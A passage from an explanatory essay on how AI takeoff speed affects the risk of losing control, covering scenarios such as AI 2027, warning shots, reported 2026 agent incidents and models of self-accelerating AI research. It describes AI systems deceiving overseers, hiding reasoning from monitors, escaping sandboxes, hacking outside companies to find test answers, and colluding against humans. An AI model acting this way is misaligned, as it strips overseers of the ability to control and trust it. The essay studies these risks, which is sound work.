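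Agent-4's secret design of its successor depends on speed more than any other part of the plot does. By then, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working at about 60 times human speed. Weaker AI systems can read most of Agent-4's research but understand only some of it, and when people ask for explanations, Agent-4 pretends that the work is too complicated for them. Lifland guesses that Agent-4 puts at least 1,000 times as much thinking into aligning its successor as human researchers could. If research moved only a few times faster than it does today, people could spend months checking each design, and Agent-4 would probably have to deceive them again with every new generation.

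A slower story might not need this secret plan, because a flawed training method could produce the same fault in each generation. Lifland thinks training may push AI systems to seek power whatever their developers intend. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, pointed out that this tendency isn't enough for the original plot, because an Agent-5 that wanted power for itself might have no reason to protect Agent-4. The slow version would then have a series of misaligned systems with different goals, which might compete with one another as well as with people.

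People could hand over decisions to AI as easily over ten years as over one, and would probably hand over more of them. In AI 2027, the AI becomes superintelligent and then waits while factories multiply. In a ten-year takeoff, companies might fill their factories with robots first. A misaligned AI could then take over a physical economy instead of having to build one, and it might not need to be superintelligent to do so.

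However, a misaligned AI that expects better AI systems to come after it may hesitate to seize power. Filan described Guive Assadi's argument that AI systems would have a selfish reason to respect human property. If they killed people and took their possessions because people had become obsolete, they would set a precedent for more advanced systems to do the same to them. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so an AI may eventually not expect anything better to replace it. He also expects that in a fast takeoff a few actors will settle the future all at once. Assadi's argument is stronger in a slow takeoff, when an AI might face many more generations of successors. It is weaker if all the AI systems could agree to take human property and still respect one another's.

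### A 2032 takeoff story

In *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), Romeo Dean, who helped write *AI 2027*, has the superhuman coder arrive in January 2033. The story then splits into a fast branch, which is roughly *AI 2027* with a later start, and a slow branch, which also has a longer takeoff.

In the fast branch, AI systems help an American company discover learning methods that need about a thousandth of the usual data. Superintelligence arrives by the end of summer 2033, after about eight months. The company knows that its AI researchers are misaligned and doesn't let them work directly on training the successor. It spends about two months working out how to make the successor love humans, and partly succeeds. The successor treats people as a child treats favourite toys, but later its values change and it loses interest in humans. It spreads through the galaxy and eventually destroys the solar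 system. People still lose control even though the takeoff starts six years later than in AI 2027 and the company prevents a secret handover like Agent-4's.

Kokotajlo found this ending unconvincing, and Dean published his objections. Kokotajlo asked why the AI would become bored, and suggested that an AI which learns quickly from little data might also have unstable values, as people do. In less than a year, it could go through the equivalent of a century of its own history and end up with very different goals. This explanation depends more on speed than Dean's does, because people would have almost no time to notice the change.

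In the slow branch, AI systems learn on the job, so they improve only as fast as people can put them to work and collect data. China, which has many more robots and researchers, gradually overtakes the United States. The two countries sabotage each other's projects, and China blockades Taiwan. China reaches superintelligence in June 2035, which makes the takeoff about two years and five months long. Dean's summary gives about 18 months "by default", and the sabotage probably explains most of the difference. This is longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one, which lasts several years, so his story doesn't show what would happen if takeoff took five or ten years.

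China's superintelligence is aligned with its leaders' values. It defeats the United States without a nuclear war, and the leaders keep most of the universe for China and share the rest with everyone else. Dean expects a slow takeoff to favour China because it has time to catch up in computing power, and to favour alignment because researchers have more time to work on it. He doesn't think China is naturally better at controlling AI.

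The slow branch's AI systems also use the same basic design as those of a decade earlier, so ten years of alignment research still applies to them. In the fast branch, a new design makes much of that research less useful. Because the branches differ in both speed and design, readers can't tell how much of the better ending comes from the longer takeoff.

The slow branch also repeats the most dangerous step of the original story. An AI researcher proposes a cheaper kind of superintelligence and argues that it will be safe, and after two months of work the Chinese leadership agrees to build it. The leaders then put it in charge of nearly a billion robots. This works out because the AI researcher is aligned and explains its work honestly. If it had been like Agent-4, the extra year and a half wouldn't have saved anyone. The leaders also probably couldn't correct or replace the new system after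 giving it all those robots, so they may no longer be in control even if they continue to get what they want.

Speed still matters at the end of this branch too. When China reaches superintelligence, the United States is only four months behind, but by then four months is a huge gap. As in the ten-year example, a small lead can become decisive if progress accelerates at the end of a longer takeoff.

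### More rivals and slower progress

In the AXRP interview, Lifland mentions a scenario by Steven Veld, whom his group mentored. Veld keeps the rapid pace of AI 2027 but changes the number of rivals. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two other American companies are just one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, and China is also in the race. One of the misaligned systems escapes and pretends that China stole it. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, the story ends with humanity keeping Earth while AI systems take the stars.

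If that comment is accurate, having several rivals makes the outcome less deadly without slowing the takeoff, but it doesn't leave people in charge of the future. The one important rival in the original story doesn't keep people in charge either. DeepCent's AI is the only one to understand what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning people. A sceptic who expects many companies to compete therefore also has to explain why their AI systems wouldn't cooperate against humans.

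Filan suggested that if three companies were equally good, only a third of the government might trust a misaligned system. Lifland wasn't sure trust would divide so evenly. A government that prefers one company's AI may use it for almost everything, and that company could then crush competitors whose models are nearly as good.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios, each with two endings. In some scenarios, AI systems automate research and improve rapidly, while in others progress levels off and AI stays limited to particular uses. The scenarios also differ in whether one developer dominates or several compete.

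In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, developers run out of good training data by 2026. The leading company makes a last attempt at progress by training a model with five times as much computing power as any earlier public model. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, investors lose interest, and by 2029 people treat AI as an ordinary tool. In the other, the model works well, and a competitor releases a similar one that anyone can download and modify. A group removes the competitor's safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use the modified model to attack companies and city governments around the world. Governments ban the release of very large models, but they can't recall copies that are already online.

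Neither ending includes a takeoff or an AI takeover. The harm in the second comes from people who use AI for their own purposes. CFG's "Big AI" scenario has capable AI agents that still need human partners, and in one of its endings a handful of companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. When AI improves gradually in these stories, the main dangers are misuse and concentrated power. This somewhat supports the view that loss of control to AI is less likely without a takeoff, but CFG reached these endings by assuming that AI remains limited, whereas a misaligned AI in a ten-year takeoff would eventually become superintelligent.

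CFG chose scenarios that were varied as well as plausible, so that policymakers could test their plans against different futures. CFG notes that the team behind *AI 2027* gave it informal feedback, so the two sets of scenarios are not fully independent.

None of these stories stretches the original plot over ten years and ends with a misaligned AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, has a long takeoff, but governments create it through a verified US-China agreement, as Rodriguez and Cox explain.

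### What these stories can show

A detailed story is easier to believe than a general claim, but every added detail makes it less likely to come true. Suppose each of the eight steps in the table has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Adding that a whistleblower leaks the memo to a particular newspaper in October makes the story more vivid but less probable. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a detailed story to be more likely than the same story with fewer details.

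Lifland accepts this trade-off. He thought at the time that the goal he and his co-authors gave Agent-4 had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, but they chose it because a story about an AI with no definite goal would be hard to discuss. Doubts about a detail like this count against the general argument only if the argument depends on that detail, and a different goal might also lead an AI to seek power.

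He also warned against making a story too ordinary. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it. Yet the chance of at least one such event is about 24% over nine months and 97% over ten years. A realistic ten-year story therefore needs surprises that nobody can predict. This is one reason to trust a ten-year story less than a nine-month one, even if both contain the same number of steps.

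It may also explain why so few people have written long stories about slow takeoffs. Lifland considers slower takeoffs plausible, but he says they are sometimes harder to analyse and feel less pressing because people can deal with them later. The shortage of such stories is therefore poor evidence that people would keep control in a slow takeoff.

A more serious problem is that a writer can probably make the story end in disaster at any speed. If Agent-4 wins in nine months because people had no time, and in ten years because people came to depend on it, the writer may have chosen the ending before finding reasons for it. Lifland acknowledged that the team expected misalignment before it started writing, and that he had no calculation to support this choice. Someone who rewrites the story with a slower takeoff usually keeps that assumption. The rewrite can then show whether a misaligned AI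 could still win, but not how likely the AI is to be misaligned after ten years of research.

To guard against arbitrary choices, the organisers of a planning workshop for the original story asked participants to write a story so plausible that a critic couldn't suggest a likelier one with the same amount of detail. This is a sensible test of a single story, but a writer can pass it at every takeoff speed without learning whether speed affects the risk. To learn that, the writer of a ten-year version would have to name the discoveries and decisions that could have saved people, and explain why ten years weren't enough for any of them.

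## Whether a slower takeoff gives warnings that people act on

The main argument that a slow takeoff is safer is that mistakes would appear first in weaker AI systems, where people could still correct them. Suppose an AI bookkeeper at a small company hides losses because its developers rewarded it for reporting profits. An auditor catches it, and the developers work out why it hid the losses and change its training before anyone puts a similar system in charge of a central bank's accounts. The bookkeeper's fraud is a warning shot, a small or medium-sized accident that shows people a larger danger before it is too late to respond.

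A warning shot prevents a loss of control only if four things happen:

1. The fault shows in a system that people can still stop.
2. People recognise the fault as a sign of the larger danger.
3. Their fix reaches the cause.
4. Everyone who could build or run a dangerous system adopts the fix.

Any of these could fail in the bookkeeper's case. An AI that understands auditing might hide losses only in years when no audit is due. The company might blame a software bug. The developers might ban the one accounting trick that the auditor found, and the AI would look for another. Or they might correct the training while a rival keeps selling bookkeepers trained the old way, which report better results.

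A slow takeoff gives investigators more time to recognise a fault, researchers more time to find its cause, and governments more time to persuade or compel every company to adopt the fix. It helps least with revealing the fault in the first place, because a misaligned AI may behave well for as long as it has no chance of taking control.

### Misalignment that people can patch until they can't

Clarke and Martin, who compared the seven takeover scenarios, use "hackability" to mean how far people can fix misalignment with case-by-case patches, such as an extra camera or a penalty for one kind of fraud. They argue that in a slow takeoff, the outcome is worst when hackability is intermediate.

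The greatest danger comes when patches work on weak AI systems but not on strong ones. Each successful repair makes people more confident, so they deploy more AI and hand over more decisions, until a system that they can't patch is already running much of the economy. The danger is smaller if patches always work, because developers can correct each fault as it appears until they have a safe superintelligence. It is also smaller if patches never work, because AI systems will keep causing accidents while they are still weak, which should persuade people to hold back until someone finds a better method.

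Takeoff speed affects how much warning people get. Suppose AI ability rises steadily from 0, at the start of the takeoff, to 100, the level at which a misaligned AI could take control. If patches stop working at 10, people will see failures they can't fix over the last 90 points, but if patches work until 95, they will see them only over the last 5. The table gives the length of this warning period.

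| Patches stop working at | Ten-year takeoff | One-year takeoff | One-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 years | 11 months | 27 days |
| 50 | 5 years | 6 months | 15 days |
| 95 | 6 months | 18 days | 36 hours |

In the ten-year takeoff, if hackability is low, people see nine years of failures that nobody can fix, which is long enough to pass laws and try different training methods. If hackability is high but incomplete, they have six months. They could have no time if the earlier patches had made them confident enough to put AI in charge of power grids and drones, because a misaligned AI might then be able to take control at level 90, before the patches failed at level 95.

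In a one-month takeoff, hackability hardly matters, because few institutions could do much in 27 days or 36 hours. Even misalignment that is easy to patch could be fatal if nobody has time to apply the patches. Clarke and Martin think this may be true of Critch's Flash Economy, where corrections might be fairly simple but people can't coordinate to make them before the new organisations are everywhere. Hackability matters more in a one-year takeoff, since some repairs take only days or weeks.

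The case for low hackability being safe is weaker than the case for high hackability. It assumes that people will stop when accidents keep happening, but in the second half of *What failure looks like* they don't. It also assumes that failures stay visible. If an AI can learn to look aligned long before it can take control, its faults will disappear from view early, and its developers may think their latest patch has worked.

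Clarke and Martin suspect that current methods are leading towards the dangerous middle, because the most practical way to train AI on difficult work is to reward results that look good to people, as developers do in Christiano's stories. But they also think that, with luck, the methods that produce the most useful AI may be easy to patch at every level of capability. Nobody yet knows whether patches would stop working, or at what level.

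### Nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and habit

People who expect warnings to work often point to countries' restraint with nuclear weapons, and people who doubt it point to fossil fuels. Climate damage became visible, and scientists recognised it and knew the cause, but countries failed to adopt the fix.

Fossil fuels remain a closer comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. People had already seen a smaller nuclear disaster at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the threat of retaliation made them sure that using the weapons again would quickly lead to catastrophe. AI accidents might provide a similar precedent, but the harm from gradually handing over control to AI could take years to appear, and experts disagree about whether it would end in catastrophe.

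Gradual progress may also leave no obvious point at which to do a thorough safety check. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and before CERN, the European physics laboratory, started its large collider, scientists examined whether it could destroy the Earth. Both projects had a definite starting point, and someone had to be satisfied before then that it was safe to go ahead. In a slow takeoff, if a model is followed by twelve successors, each 20% more capable than the one before, the last is about nine times as capable as the original, yet no single release looks like a big step.

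People may also get used to AI. A driver who checks a new navigation app against the road signs will probably stop checking after a few months of correct directions. Similarly, people who have worked with AI for years without a disaster may come to see warnings about it as alarmist.

A long period without a serious AI accident would give people some reason to feel reassured, but only to the extent that misaligned AI would have caused one by then. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems are misaligned, and that misaligned systems would have a 20% chance of causing a serious accident in any given year, while aligned ones never would. After five years without a serious accident, they should lower their estimate to about 25%. But if misaligned systems would behave well until they could take control, five years without an accident would be equally likely with either kind of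 AI, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

### The incidents of 2026

The year 2026 offers a first test of whether people act on warnings. In July, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over five days and concluded that the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a test instead of solving it, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

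KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar problems at other developers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked another company, and Google said in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. So faults do appear in systems that people can still stop. However, many of these systems were taking tests of their hacking ability, in which the developers wanted them to attack something, though not a real company. This makes the incidents weaker evidence about how AI behaves in an office or a hospital.

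More worrying faults may be harder to see. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that employees at both companies fear some unreleased models are too dangerous to release. Some of these models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to a fuller account in IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The claims come from unnamed people. Somebody evidently noticed the concealment in these cases, but nobody can count the cases that monitors missed.

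People recognised the faults that surfaced, but often late. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. The public learned about Google's incidents about four months after they happened, and only because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

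California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. It also says that OpenAI missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). No court has tested these claims, and the higher figure isn't a count of successful attacks. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that every large developer faces such risks, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

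After investigating the July break-in, OpenAI treated it as a sign of something larger, and in August it called the incident a "warning shot". The delays matter more in a faster takeoff. Four months is about 3% of a ten-year takeoff, but nearly half of the nine months that *AI 2027* allows between the superhuman coder and superintelligence.

### Fixing the container or the cause

Most of OpenAI's fixes after July dealt with containment. The company isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and increased monitoring. These measures make it harder for an agent to escape, but they don't change what the agent will try to do. On 20 September, after OpenAI had done some of this work, another research model escaped its restricted environment during training and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the training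 run continued for two hours before anyone intervened.

OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI repaired them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. The company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

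METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

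The cause of the July incident is probably harder to fix than the container. In its own report, OpenAI attributed the incident to an unusual combination of test conditions, the model's great persistence and the way several agents interacted. Persistence is partly what customers pay for, since an agent that gives up at the first error message isn't much use. Training it away may make a model safer but harder to sell. A developer who keeps it has to rely on the agent learning which obstacles to leave alone.

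In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, it said, the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). About seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. If the new model goes beyond its instructions less often, OpenAI may have removed the tendency, or only the cases it knew how to test for.

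Anthropic has done more to address the cause. It is revising the environments in which its models learn by trial and error, and the data for the earlier stage of training, to improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But the company doesn't plan to start training its next model until January 2027 at the earliest, so it will be some time before anyone can tell whether the changes worked.

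### Who adopted the fixes

Some fixes spread easily. OpenAI found a flaw in a widely used data compression program while testing its own defences. The program's maintainers released corrected versions, which protect anyone who installs them. Installing an update takes almost no effort, whereas retraining a model or delaying its release can make a company lose its lead.

Fixes that slow development have spread much less. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, so that researchers have time to study it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. If Anthropic won't yet adopt the longer wait alone, its rivals are unlikely to do so voluntarily. Zuckerberg had already rejected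 a coordinated approach.

People other than developers would also have to adopt the fixes. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that in October, agents that the research company Trajectory Labs was testing repeatedly tried to reach private information on the live website of another organisation, Epoch AI.

The most important fixes were not adopted in 2026. Politicians could have made the fixes compulsory, but the White House settled for the companies' promise to police themselves. After the report about unreleased models, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but he dismissed the fears as a distraction and no reason for regulation, according to Tom's Hardware's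 *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

### Whether the warnings worked

On a hopeful reading, the companies reacted strongly to fairly small accidents. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached only five customer datasets. Within five months, OpenAI had paused training, shelved a model and announced that outside researchers would get access to its experimental models and training data. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and had paused general releases of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that the company's setbacks had led to "costly delays". By comparison, governments took decades to respond this much to climate change.

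It is unclear how much of this the accidents caused. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the training delay. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, and the first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. A slower takeoff would give people more time to respond to accidents, but it might also make a response seem less urgent.

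On the other reading, the warnings led to patches while development continued. OpenAI paused training for 11 days and was selling a more capable model within seven weeks of resuming. Anthropic kept releasing new models for most of the autumn, and it continues smaller-scale research during the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. The company has also said it will extend the delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January.

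The blogger thezvi criticizes that essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far from adequate for the superintelligence the companies are racing to build. If he is right on both points, this is the case Clarke and Martin fear most, because safeguards that work on today's models give people a reason to keep building stronger ones.

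The less hopeful reading fits the events better so far. People recognised the faults, but the fixes mostly dealt with containment, and nobody widely adopted the more demanding ones. Five months is a short time to judge by, though. OpenAI repaired its test environments in days, but developing new training methods and passing laws may each take years. A slow takeoff would allow that time, while a fast one might end with only the quick repairs in place.

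Fewer incidents in 2027 wouldn't show that the underlying cause had been fixed, because a temporary patch would also reduce them. A better test would be to put a model that had been through the new training in a securely isolated copy of its working environment, remove the extra safeguards, and see whether it still stayed within its instructions. If several generations of increasingly capable models passed, and researchers had good evidence that the models couldn't tell they were being tested, the fix would be much more likely to have addressed the cause.

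## How takeoff speed enters an estimate of risk

An estimate of total risk has to cover every speed at which takeoff might happen. To get it, one multiplies the probability of each speed by the risk at that speed and adds up the results:

P(L) = P(fast) × P(L | fast) + P(medium) × P(L | medium) + P(slow) × P(L | slow)

Here L is loss of control, and a medium takeoff falls between fast and slow. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate how the total changes when someone becomes convinced that a fast takeoff is unlikely.

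| Takeoff | Risk at that speed | Probability before | Adds to total | Probability after | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 30% | 12 points | 10% | 4 points |
| Medium | 20% | 40% | 8 points | 30% | 6 points |
| Slow | 10% | 30% | 3 points | 60% | 6 points |
| Total | | 100% | 23% | 100% | 16% |

Cutting the probability of a fast takeoff by two-thirds lowers the total risk by less than a third, because the lost probability moves to other speeds, which have risks of their own. Someone certain of a slow takeoff would still put the risk at 10%.

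How far the total risk falls depends on how steeply risk rises with speed. If the three risks were 40%, 10% and 1%, the same change of mind would cut the total from about 16% to 8%. So two people can agree on the probability of every speed and still disagree about whether a slow takeoff is good news. Researchers now have fairly detailed models of how fast takeoff might be, but much less evidence about the risk at each speed.

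### When AI research speeds itself up

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on a feedback model of AI software. Software efficiency is how much AI ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Suppose efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research ever done doubles. If r is 1.5, each doubling of that total multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. At r = 1, the pace stays the same. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 119% as long, and progress slows down.

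These differences add up. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of AI training, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues use. The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, would take.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% as long | 20 months |
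| 1.0 | Equally long | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 119% as long | Just over 9 years |

Chan's co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of past AI research, which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third is entirely above 1. Using the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else held it back.

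That figure also depends on how much adding researchers speeds up research at any one time, which r alone doesn't determine. The averages imply that doubling the workforce makes research about 2.6 times faster, which is surprising because the same paper warns that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work. If doubling the workforce made research only 1.4 times faster and r stayed the same, progress would take more than three and a half years to become ten times faster. A value of r above 1 therefore makes progress accelerate but doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff.

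The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Developers were buying many more chips during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, and some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the chips. In that case, r is lower than estimated. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, so r could be higher than estimated.

The calculation also starts from today's pace, but the workforce might jump in size when AI takes over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though they think the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands. A jump of that size could make the first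 doubling much shorter than 4.5 months, but only if the new researchers had everything else they needed.

### What could hold the feedback back

AIs that do research need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, so a million more of them would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same data centre. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a larger AI workforce could keep speeding up progress with the same chips. In the other, experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. Chan and colleagues consider the question open, because researchers can sometimes predict how a large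 system will behave from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of a research project 100 times faster than people, while people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. The project then takes about 11% of the original time, which makes it about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than ten times faster. If people had to do only 1% of the work, the limit would be 100 times faster.

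The kind of progress AI makes therefore matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models efficiency gains, which let the same chips supply more AI labour, and capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks only humans can do. In the example, running more copies of the same AI brings research closer to the tenfold limit, but only a more capable AI can raise the limit.

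Training also takes time. Large training runs can last three months or more, so twenty generations that each needed a new three-month run would take at least five years, however quickly AI systems came up with ideas. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model or by making training more efficient. In August 2026, AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to include the training that developers need before they can use a software improvement. The change lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs and made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower overall.

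Feedback can also start and then run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process but can't improve another. If each part uses half of the computing power, eliminating the first only halves the total needed. They also think AI may improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, before it improves as quickly at messier work. Such a partial takeoff could still produce an AI that is extremely good at breaking into computers.

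### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues also examine whether AI progress could already accelerate without any growth in human staff or computing power. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that developers need about 15% more algorithmic efficiency to raise the index by one point. They also assume that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if each new point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

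Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the experience of Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that another model, Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely an overestimate, and that total research effort would increase by even less because research also needs chips.

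However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, it would have just reached the threshold. AI Futures Project reports that an earlier survey at Anthropic found a 1.25-fold gain in September 2025, about seven months before the fourfold figure. So most of the gain may well be recent, although the earlier survey covered only some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

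Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Another METR (2026) note reports that Anthropic estimated the overall speed-up of its research at "well short of" twofold. The note's author guesses that it will reach twofold when AI makes researchers about 3.5 times more productive, which could happen within the next year or so.

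Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or about fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about five times would be enough. The answer depends largely on how strongly computing power limits research, which is also where Whitfill and Wu's two models differ. If Anthropic is right, AI can take over most of the work without dramatically changing the pace of progress.

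For this reason, the share of research that AI does is a poor measure of takeoff speed. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But AI may have taken over the easiest work first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the first hours of picking will go well, but the farmer will learn little from them about the rest of the tree.

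Measurements of AI ability give some evidence of a faster pace, though it comes mostly from one model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own figures, which show the company's models gaining about 16 points a year on the index until Mythos Preview in April 2026. The new rate is 1.86 times the old one if the trend changed after Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it changed after Opus 4.6. Neither figure is a reliable measure of the trend, because both depend heavily on one new model. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's score to the public version of the index and found a less impressive jump, but at least one of the other scores in his graph doesn't match the published one. Mythos Preview may also have been a larger model than its predecessors, in which case some of the extra progress came from more computing power rather than from AI doing research.

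This evidence suggests that the feedback was real and getting stronger in the first half of 2026, but probably still too weak to sustain itself. But a single threshold can't show how long takeoff will last, because the strength of the feedback will keep changing after AI crosses it.

### How long forecasters expect takeoff to last

Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told AXRP that his median for the time from the automated coder to superintelligence is two years, and that his 80th percentile is ten years, or perhaps a bit more. He therefore gives a slow takeoff a probability of about 50% if "slow" means more than two years, and about 20% if it means more than ten.

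His group's updates in 2026 mostly changed its timelines. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the group estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the story's speed, the nine months from its superhuman coder to superintelligence would become a year. But the comparison covers only the years before takeoff. Events could keep up with the story until 2027 and then fall far behind if one of the bottlenecks proved severe.

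The August forecasts also include large adjustments for what the model leaves out. Lifland forecast a shorter takeoff than the model predicted, mainly because AI may automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His colleague Brendan Halstead thinks that including chip production would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely, so he capped many of his simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case real research has delays that the model misses. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are based on judgment rather than the model. His figures also end when AI matches top human experts, before superintelligence.

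Other forecasts are hard to compare because they are about different things. MacAskill forecasts the pace of progress, and expects three to five years' worth in the first year after AI automates its own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) estimated the chance that "effective compute", which combines computing power and software efficiency, would start growing three times faster by 2029. The median expert estimate was 20%, and the median superforecaster estimate was 8%. Both groups answered before the rapid automation of 2026. Their estimates also combine speed with timing, so someone who expects a very fast takeoff starting in 2031 could still give a low probability.

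None of these forecasts justifies treating either a fast or a slow takeoff as certain. If a slow takeoff has a probability of 20–50% and carries the 10% risk from the invented table, it adds between 2 and 5 percentage points to the total risk.

### How dangerous each speed would be

The 2021 survey that gave Christiano's gradual scenarios twice the weight of the classic one is sometimes taken as evidence that slow takeoffs are more dangerous. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to say how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. The averages were:

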